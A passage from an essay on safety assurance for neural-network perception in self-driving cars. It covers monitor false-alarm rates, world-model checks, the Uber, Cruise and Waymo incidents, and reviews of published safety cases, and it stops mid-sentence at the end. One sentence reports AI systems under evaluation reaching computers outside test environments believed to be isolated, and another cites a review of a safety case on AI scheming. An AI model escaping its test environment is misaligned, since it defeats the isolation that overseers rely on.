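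Results also vary with the choice of unfamiliar pictures. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing detectors are strongly biased towards particular datasets, and its own method isn't the best on every dataset. Such tests leave out the pictures that matter most for a car, because nobody has collected them.

### One real alarm in 527

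Suppose a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar encounters and raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar ones, and that one encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A million encounters then include 100 unfamiliar ones, which cause 95 alarms. The other 999,900 cause 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 1/527

A car that passes 100 pedestrians a day would have five false alarms a day and a real one about every three and a half months. A driver would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the car braked hard at every alarm, the monitor would probably cause more accidents than it prevented.

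Catching more unfamiliar encounters barely helps, since even 100% detection would only bring the figure to about one in 501. Fewer false alarms help a great deal:

| False alarms in familiar encounters | Real alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 1 in 106 |
| 0.04% | about 1 in 5 |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 2 |

The share of alarms that are real depends just as much on how common unfamiliar encounters are. If they made up 0.4% of all encounters, as in the earlier Good-Turing example, about one in 14 of the original monitor's alarms would be real. The monitor could also raise an alarm only after flagging several frames in a row, which would remove isolated errors but not a false alarm caused by an odd shop window that stays in view.

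### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The network may be right about a picture that sets off an alarm for being unfamiliar. For example, it may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume. The network can also miss someone in a picture much like those it was trained on, which is more dangerous because no alarm goes off.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may include too few pictures of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the training data do cover, because of the training settings the developers chose. A detector that measures distance from the training pictures is unlikely to flag a sign of this third kind.

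Suppose that in the million encounters above, the network misses half the pedestrians in the 100 unfamiliar encounters and 0.1% of the rest. It then misses 50 people in unfamiliar encounters and about 1,000 in familiar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would warn of fewer than one miss in twenty.

Those rates are invented, but real networks make many mistakes on familiar pictures. The detector in *CUBICS* missed about a third of the people even on clear days, although its training pictures came from the same collection. Some of the people it missed were probably too far away or too well hidden to matter to a car.

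Dario and colleagues therefore treat monitors that predict the network's errors as a separate category. One of their examples looks for traffic signs that a detector has probably missed. Another looks for outputs that are inconsistent from one frame to the next, such as an object that disappears or changes its label.

### A car that predicts what it will see

Jha and colleagues base a safety argument on checks over time. A self-driving car keeps a world model, typically a list of the objects around it with their positions, speeds and likely intentions. In model-centred assurance, engineers have to justify this model. It must be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that looks safe in the model is also safe on the street. A model that contains a pedestrian who isn't there can make the car too cautious, but one that leaves out a real pedestrian can make a dangerous action look safe.

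Jha and colleagues reverse the usual direction of perception, which runs from the sensors to the world model. Their car uses its world model to predict what each sensor should report next, then compares the prediction with the actual report. A small difference leads to a small correction, while a large one is a "surprise", which indicates that a sensor, its interpretation or the world model is wrong, or that something unexpected has happened on the street.

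The paper contains no mathematics and no case study, but it compares the method to a Kalman filter, a standard way to track moving objects. Suppose the world model predicts a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, with a typical error of 1 metre, and the camera's estimates have a typical error of 2 metres. If the camera reports *z* metres, the filter's new estimate is

30 + *K*(*z* − 30), with *K* = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

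A report of 29 metres moves the estimate to 29.8. With both sources of error, the typical difference between the predicted and reported distances is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 metres. A report of 20 metres would differ from the prediction by about four and a half times that much, so the car should look for a cause instead of averaging the report into its estimate.

The car can respond to a surprise in three ways. It can ignore a faulty sensor for a while, revise its world model, or change its situation, for instance by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles its camera. A slower reasoning layer chooses among these. If the camera first reports a van on a motorway and then a bicycle, this layer can infer that the bicycle is painted on the van, because bicycles aren't allowed on motorways. It can also add "ghosts" to the world model, such as a car that might be hidden behind a truck,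 so that the plan stays safe if one appears. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) proposes a similar division between fast perception and slower reasoning.

Remembering earlier observations is an advantage. If the braking car had detected the man before he picked up the carton, the world model would predict that he was still there, and his disappearance would be a surprise. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 lost this advantage whenever an object's label changed, because it then discarded the object's track.

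But if he comes out of a doorway already carrying the carton, the model predicts an empty kerb and the network reports one, so the prediction error is zero. Jha and colleagues describe the same weakness in a system that cannot detect red cars. It neither predicts nor detects them, so nothing seems wrong until it hits one.

Their remedy is to find such systematic faults before release. Testers generate a simulated world, let the perception system build its world model from it, and compare the two. Jha and colleagues think a few million simulated miles could give reasonable assurance, because the testers are looking for broad faults, not extremely rare cases. This would reveal a failure to see red cars. A failure to see large cartons is harder to detect, because the miss lasts too long to cause a surprise but may be too rare to show up in the simulation unless testers think to include cartons.

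In slides for a talk with the same title, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) stated that the approach needed experimental validation and that some now existed. *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (2022) tested a monitor based on these ideas. One layer of the monitor learns which combinations of inputs, outputs and explanations are normal for the network, and another uses the broader context. The paper reports that the monitor worked on image classification and object detection, both for unfamiliar inputs and for things out of place in their surroundings. This supports the idea of a warning based on context, but it doesn't test the larger claim that a car with such a world model would respond safely to surprises.

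### Reliability estimates that follow the weather

A monitor could also use an estimate of how well the network works in the present conditions. *CUBICS* can provide one by updating its record for each situation as new data arrive. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the network processes pictures in a moving car without controlling the car. If the car's estimated probability of rain is 80%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

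In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates started from no knowledge and converged on the true failure rates. They remained appropriately less certain for rare situations. But the car's situation was always known, so the simulation didn't test the split updates.

Another experiment moved up to half of the clear-day results into the records for snowy nights and for fog at dawn or dusk. *CUBICS* concludes that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and don't create false confidence. That conclusion seems weaker for rare conditions. The record for fog at dawn or dusk contains only 22 people and gives an expected recall of 25%. If 1% of the clear-day results, about 42 people, went into that record by mistake, the expected recall would double to 51%. By the *CUBICS* formula, its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, although the paper says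 it rises.

The experiments also used pictures in which people had already labelled the pedestrians. On the road there are no such labels, so the system needs another way to detect that the network has missed a pedestrian. *CUBICS* leaves integrating runtime monitors to future work.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) calculates a confidence score for a self-parking car during the drive. The paper traces the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to measurable conditions and turns the resulting fault tree into a Bayesian network, like the earlier one for rain and friction. Each condition has numeric bands. Heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, the densest fog is visibility below 60 metres, and low speed is below 31 km/h.

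The score also reflects the object detector's uncertainty. The method measures this by running the detector several times on the same picture, with random units switched off each time, and checking how much the outputs vary. Experts supply the initial probabilities for the Bayesian network, and simulation data can refine them.

A program also refined the ODD limits from simulated drives, and its rules show why someone should check them. For the same light and visibility, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h unless the rain is too heavy. If the fog values are metres of visibility, as in the table of bands, the rules for heavier rain at speeds above 56.64 km/h allow driving when visibility is 2,615 metres or less, but not when it is better.

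Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance showed that the score can be calculated during a drive, using a simulator in which a script changed the weather. They give no figures on whether low scores preceded missed pedestrians, so the demonstration does not show that the score is a useful warning.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

Mud on the lens affects both the network and any monitor that uses the same camera. A monitor trained on the same images may also have learned the same mistakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that shared data and shared internal representations can make parts of a system fail together. They add that how useful a learned model is as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates.

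A monitor's usefulness depends on how often it works when the network has failed. Suppose the network misses 1,000 pedestrians in a million encounters. A monitor that catches 95% of these misses leaves 50 undetected. One that catches 95% of all dangerous situations in a test, but only half of those in which the network fails, leaves 500. A test can distinguish between these monitors only if it includes real failures of this particular network.

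It is hard to make the monitor independent of the system it watches. Jha and colleagues point out that a monitor that builds its own picture of the world with conventional software will probably be less accurate than the network, and so will raise false alarms. If it were just as accurate, the car wouldn't need the network. If the monitor uses its own neural network, that network has to be assured too, and they expect developers to spend less effort on it than on the main one. They therefore accept that the monitor may share sensors and software with the system, and they rely on different kinds of sensor to fail independently.

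That assumption is plausible for glare, which dazzles a camera but not a radar. It is less plausible for heavy snow, which can affect both. A simple monitor with a narrow task partly avoids the dilemma. For example, a laser scanner that only measures the distance to the nearest solid object doesn't need a full picture of the street.

### When no reaction is safe

A correct alarm is useful only if the car still has a safe option. The car needs 21 metres to brake to a stop, so if the man is 25 metres away when he comes into view, the monitor has about 0.3 seconds, or nine frames, to raise the alarm. A monitor that waits for ten alarms in a row would be too late.

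Braking can itself cause a collision. Suppose another car follows at the same speed, 13.9 metres per second, and can brake equally hard, but its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The driver needs a gap of 13.9 × 1.5 metres, or about 21 metres, and will hit the braking car if the gap is only 15 metres. Such a collision would be hard to defend if only one alarm in 527 were real.

Ma and colleagues want the system to check that its backup action is feasible before relying on it. Even waiting can be unsafe. A car that repeatedly hesitates at a junction can cause a deadlock or make other drivers less predictable, and a walking robot with a heavy load may have to shift its footing before it can stand still.

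A gentler reaction is better when the alarm is uncertain. If the car slows to 30 km/h when its surroundings look unfamiliar, its stopping distance drops from 21 metres to about 9, and the driver behind has time to adjust. This works for alarms that come early, such as those for fog ahead or a street full of carnival floats. A monitor can't detect the man behind a parked van until he steps out, so the car must already be going slowly.

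## Accidents, recalls and fleet records

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into a street in Santa Monica, California, from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The SUV may have hidden the child until it was too late to stop, but the other conditions were reasons to drive slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation. In several other cases, official documents already give a good idea of which assumption failed.

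### The Uber collision in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Uber limited its tests around Tempe to speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), non-highway roads, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It set no limit on lighting. The car was doing about 44 mph on a dry, street-lit road that Uber had mapped, so it met every stated condition of the ODD. None of the car's systems reported a fault.

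The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions. If the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
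|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the road throughout, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. Each time it changed her label, it lost her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving sideways. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and would have needed nearly 27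 metres to stop, even if it had immediately braked at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s².

The car didn't brake then either. Uber worried about false alarms, so the software held back braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software didn't alert the operator during that second. It then sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only when that would prevent a collision. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

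The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

Uber's models of the system and its surroundings were both wrong. The model of the surroundings did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber wrongly relied on the operator to keep watching the road. The system model did not account for how unstable labels would affect the path predictions. The ODD did not exclude pedestrians who cross mid-block, and could not easily have done so, because they can appear on almost any street.

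Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Engineers could make this change without knowing why the labels kept changing, so some problems can be fixed even when engineers can't interpret the network.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres.

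Cruise told NHTSA in its November 2023 recall report, which covered 950 vehicles, that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The taxi was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact, but it should have stayed where it was after running someone over. The system model was wrong about how reliably the car could distinguish the two kinds of collision. The rule about pulling over also relied on an assumption about the surroundings, that nobody was under the car.

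A San Francisco street at night was within the taxi's ODD, but an ODD normally includes little about the situation just after a crash. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so a developer could test for a long time without encountering one.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars stopped, but in the autumn of 2025 some drove on before the bus had finished. Waymo described the cause in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025).

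The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the feature could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and make the car move off, which had not happened before the release. The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

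The context model included school buses, and the cars had recognised them. The mistake was in the system model, because the developers apparently hadn't anticipated how one part of the software depended on another. The mistake is also a specification insufficiency. The remedy gave priority to staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way.

The problem continued. The Austin school district in Texas documented 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as writing that five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about the updates. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had the update yet.

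A later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear, dry daylight. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A safety argument that relies on remote staff to settle doubtful cases needs a model of how often they are wrong, as well as a model of the network.

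In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Its reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy date.

### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Again, the context model included the hazard and the sensors detected it, but the car responded wrongly.

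Waymo had no final fix when it filed the recall for 3,791 vehicles. Instead, it narrowed their approved scope of operation, or operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. So the ODD hadn't fully excluded floods before. With floods excluded, the safety argument depends on predicting which roads will flood.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars failing to respond correctly to freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing attributes the Bay Area events to the cars giving too much priority to other freeway hazards, not recognising the construction zone, or both. The first would be a specification insufficiency and the second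 a performance insufficiency, but the filing doesn't separate them.

Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that Waymo had narrowed the scope of operation on 6 November to avoid closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened despite the restriction. No one was hurt in these 11 incidents. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

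A second recall that day followed a collision in May. Tiền Phong describes a car that correctly stopped for a police officer's hand signal at a junction. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car drove off and hit another vehicle. As in the Uber collision, the software lost information it had already obtained, because it did not keep the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight.

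False assumptions about context also occur outside driving. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that systems under evaluation had reached computers outside their test environments, which the testers had believed were isolated.

Waymo's developers had thought of school buses, floods, construction zones and hand signals, so a longer list of conditions would not have prevented most of these failures. This is evidence against putting all one's effort into completing the list. But recalls deal mainly with problems that people can recognise and name, so a network that misses one man with a carton in one city might never lead to a recall.

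### What the crash record shows

A fleet's crash record can include failures that nobody has identified, because it covers crashes whatever their cause. Waymo, which has the longest driverless record, compares its crash count with a benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

*Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the company's figures up to March 2026. The counts below are calculated from the published differences and percentages, and the intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the benchmark is exact.

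| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | about 48 | about 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployed | about 373 | about 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any injury | about 862 | about 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo itself puts the first difference at 47 crashes where Alvarez has 45, which makes almost no difference to the interval.

These reductions are too large to be due to chance. One edition of Waymo's data page reports 76 fewer pedestrian injury crashes, a 93% reduction, which implies about six crashes against a benchmark of 82. Over those miles, the cars must have met many people who were carrying things or were partly hidden. The total would be higher if the cars regularly injured such people, so we can tell that they don't without interpreting a network.

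The human benchmark needs more scrutiny than the fleet's crash count. In one edition of its data, Waymo put the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Judging the fleet's Phoenix miles by the San Francisco benchmark would make the fleet look almost four times better there. Waymo therefore has to weight the benchmark by where its cars drive, and any error in that weighting carries over to the comparison with human drivers.

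Researchers have used other benchmarks too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues, several of whom work for Waymo. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types, of which collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars, and its results are consistent with those of the two studies. If one type falls by 95% while all crashes fall by 80%, its share drops to a quarter of what it was, and an analyst can see that drop without knowing the distance driven.

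Insurance claims offer a way to compare safety without relying on crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% against drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. This second comparison is a stricter test because part of Waymo's advantage over the average driver could come from having newer cars.

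### Deaths, new cities and new software

We can't yet tell from the record how often Waymo's cars cause deaths. At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers would have about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall short of the 275 million miles that the failure-free rule requires to show that the cars match the human rate. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week and has probably passed 275 million since, but a comparison with human drivers on the same streets would need a benchmark for those streets.

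New cities have the same problem on a smaller scale. In its September 2025 release, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because the cars had driven too few miles there. As of June 2026, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers. But human drivers with that average would have none about 30% of the time. The argument that the cars are safe in Atlanta therefore still rests mostly on the city's similarity to those where Waymo has operated longer.

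The software changes as well, and the total mixes many versions. At three serious-injury crashes in 220 million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have one about every 18 weeks. If a new release doubled the rate, there would be one about every nine weeks, and Waymo might well replace the release before anyone could detect the increase. The release that caused the school-bus problem was in wide use for about two months. It caused no known collisions of that kind, so the fault did not appear in the crash statistics.

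The record also covers only one company, Waymo. Waymo's miles are not evidence about a different network in a different car, which could fail in other ways.

### What reaches the public

NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of a media report, and the Austin bus that Waymo's car passed in January had cameras to record drivers who fail to stop. Similar incidents in a district without such cameras may never become known. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus that morning, but a file on Waymo alone would not have included them.

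Hindsight makes the failures look easier to foresee than they were. Labels may have changed as often on many trips that ended without harm as they did before the Uber collision, so the changes may not have been a clear warning. Investigators rarely have records of those trips to compare. Almost any accident can be explained afterwards by a missing assumption, so a collection of such explanations cannot show how many accidents a better model would have prevented. The recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, because the same kind of failure recurred after the company had identified it and tried to fix it.

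Companies also write much of the record themselves. Cruise didn't mention in its first reports to NHTSA that its taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the omission. Waymo described the defects in its recall filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, but left the field for the cause blank in all three. In the flood filing, Waymo wrote that the car continued into the water at reduced speed, but didn't mention that the flood then swept the car away, which The Washington Times (2026) reported a week later.

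## Published safety cases and what outside reviewers found

Few companies publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the ML component of a pedestrian-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Even so, the industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project had to remove most traces of which company contributed what. The case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that covers an ML component.

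### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a network that finds stop signs. At each stage the developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern, and each stage depends on knowledge of the surroundings.

| Stage | What the developers do | What they need to know about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
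| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | Where the car will drive and how often it meets a stop sign |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable targets | Which conditions affect the pictures, and how strongly they vary |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the pictures | What the camera will see on those roads |
| 4. Learning | Train several networks and choose one | How dangerous a missed sign is compared with a false one |
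| 5. Verification | Test on new pictures and, where possible, prove properties | Which realistic conditions are hardest |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network, test it in place and monitor it | Whether the earlier assumptions still hold |

In the example, the network must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and must keep false reports of a sign below 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, the 1% limit would still allow almost 18 false reports a minute, so the rest of the car has to filter them out.

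The network must also perform well across the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the developers need pictures of every combination that can occur. Their pictures come from Germany, so they remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add synthetic pictures because the collection has too few pictures of heavy rain.

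At the verification stage, the developers add artificial fog until the network no longer meets its target. In an illustrative plot, this happens at a fog level of 0.5. The result is useful only if fog on the road stays below that level and resembles the artificial fog. At the last stage, use of the system can reveal hazards that the first stage missed. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they found during deployment that it could classify tissue correctly but mark too little of it on the map, so they had to return to the hazard analysis.

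Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that developers can derive the right behaviour for a system only if the description of its ODD is complete, and that a complete description is particularly hard to give for open surroundings. They recommend that safety engineers and ML developers work out the description together, and perhaps add a separate argument that it is sufficient. AMLAS therefore shows where an argument needs a context model, but the developers still have to supply one.

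### SMIRK's small world

SMIRK avoids this difficulty by working in surroundings simple enough to describe. Its ODD is a simple rural road with green fields, an overhead sun, clear weather and no other traffic. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and meets at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Each pedestrian is a copy of one of eight figures from the simulator's catalogue, and other objects appear only if they are scripted.

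When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data. If the difference is too large, SMIRK doesn't brake.

Even for this small world, the safety case needed 34 kinds of documents and evidence and 185 gigabytes of data. Borg and colleagues trained the network on three of the figures. Engineers who had no part in the training then tested it on 208,884 pictures of a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids.

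| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The top row would be higher if the count left out pictures without a pedestrian.)

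The network alone produces too many false detections, which Borg and colleagues give as a reason for adding the anomaly detector. They conclude that the two together meet every requirement. But the limit in the last row doesn't match the written requirement, which allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences. The results table uses a limit of 3%. One of these figures may be a mistake, but if the written requirement is correct, neither version of SMIRK passes.

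The same row shows that misses cluster strongly. The network alone misses about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. About one sequence in 760 contains two or more misses, even in a simulator with perfect weather. That is 70 times as many as if the misses were independent, when the rate would be about one in 53,000.

### The rejected road worker

The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correct ones. According to the published breakdown, 2,546 of these (92%) were pictures of the road worker, the only man in the test. His work clothes may have made him look unfamiliar. All the rejections happened within 50 metres. If he appears in about a third of the pedestrian pictures at that range, as the scripts suggest, the detector rejected about 9% of his. That would exceed the 7% limit on missed pedestrians, although the average across all three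 pedestrians is well within it.

In the hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can't do anything if SMIRK brakes suddenly for no reason, so they designed it to leave unfamiliar cases to the driver. This design relies on an assumption about context, that the driver is paying attention, and Uber's reliance on its operator in Tempe shows how badly that assumption can fail. SMIRK would also handle the man with the carton poorly. Even if the network detected him, the anomaly detector might reject him for looking unusual, and SMIRK continues to reject any object it has already rejected.

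In tests of the whole system, SMIRK did brake for the road worker in all four of his scenarios. It braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres a second. They would have met after about a second, in which firm braking could have slowed the car by about 7 metres a second. Borg and colleagues don't explain why the brakes had so little effect. Both collisions still count as passes because SMIRK is only required to start braking.

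Borg and colleagues report many other gaps. The anomaly detector is off within 10 metres because it can't reliably tell cylinders from people at that range. The non-human test objects are all simple solids, so the results give little idea of how SMIRK would react to a dog or a road sign. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The 93% target comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked it in simulation but did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

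One strength of the case is that its requirements and results are public, so an outsider can easily find these weaknesses by comparing the two limits or counting the rejected pictures.

### How Waymo builds its case

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not all the supporting evidence. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the method. Waymo divides hazards into three layers: architectural (formerly called hardware), behavioural (how the car drives) and operational (the fleet in service). In each layer, it defines the hazards and what counts as acceptable, then chooses indicators that connect the two.

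Waymo's recent failures fit this division fairly well. The software release that made cars drive away from school buses belongs to the behavioural layer. The remote assistant who wrongly answered "No" belongs to the operational layer, and a safety case that covered only the network would have left the assistant out.

Waymo also uses a Case Credibility Assessment to check whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy, and to record counter-arguments. The case changes over time. During development, safety emerges from the design. Before launch, Waymo predicts the risk will be acceptable, and experience on the road then adds confidence.

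According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), each decision to launch applies to a particular configuration of the system, vehicle, use and operational design domain (ODD). A board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams resolves safety issues. The executives all work for the company that wants to launch, which is a reason for outsiders to check the case too.

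### The review of Aurora's trucks

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, had its safety case reviewed by Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, in *Today's Trucking*, describes the three-month review. Edge Case examined the structure of the case and a representative sample of the evidence, and compared the documents with US government guidance and industry standards.

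Edge Case found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". These findings are useful, but they are mostly about the quality of the case, and a well-structured case can still contain a false assumption, such as one about where pedestrians walk.

Reviewers who read only a sample of the documents are likely to find common faults but can easily miss a single serious one. If one document contains an error that undermines the whole case and the reviewers read a random tenth of the documents, they have a 90% chance of missing it. They can improve their chances of finding it by choosing the documents that the most important claims depend on.

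Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Aurora disclosed this and said he had no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. That only partly addresses the concern about independence, since the reviewers knew he sat on their company's board. Publishing the full report and the list of sampled evidence would help more, because other engineers could then judge the findings.

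### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A reviewer can also look for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a claim if they were true. Some contradict the claim itself. For example, "the network misses people whose heads are hidden" contradicts the claim that the braking car reports every pedestrian. Others weaken the link between the evidence and the claim. If the test pictures come from the same few streets as the training pictures, the results may be accurate but are weak evidence of how the network performs on other streets.

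Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) part of writing the case. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explain how reviewers can use the framework by going through the argument one step at a time and attaching each doubt to the claim it affects. The developers can then show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the claim. If a doubt remains, the developers have to assess the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

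The framework also requires a reason why each set of smaller claims is enough to support the larger one, and unstated assumptions tend to surface there. For instance, Borg and colleagues chose SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurs at least once. The unstated assumption is that two conditions are enough to reveal a fault. If SMIRK only failed for a child who was far away and standing still, these scenarios would miss it, because none of them combines all three conditions.

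In Assurance 2.0, a "theory" is the general account of why a method works. A theory of pairwise testing would describe when faults depend on only two conditions, and a reviewer could ask whether a neural network's faults do.

Reviewers can also assess how strongly a piece of evidence *E* supports a claim *C* by comparing how likely it is in each case:

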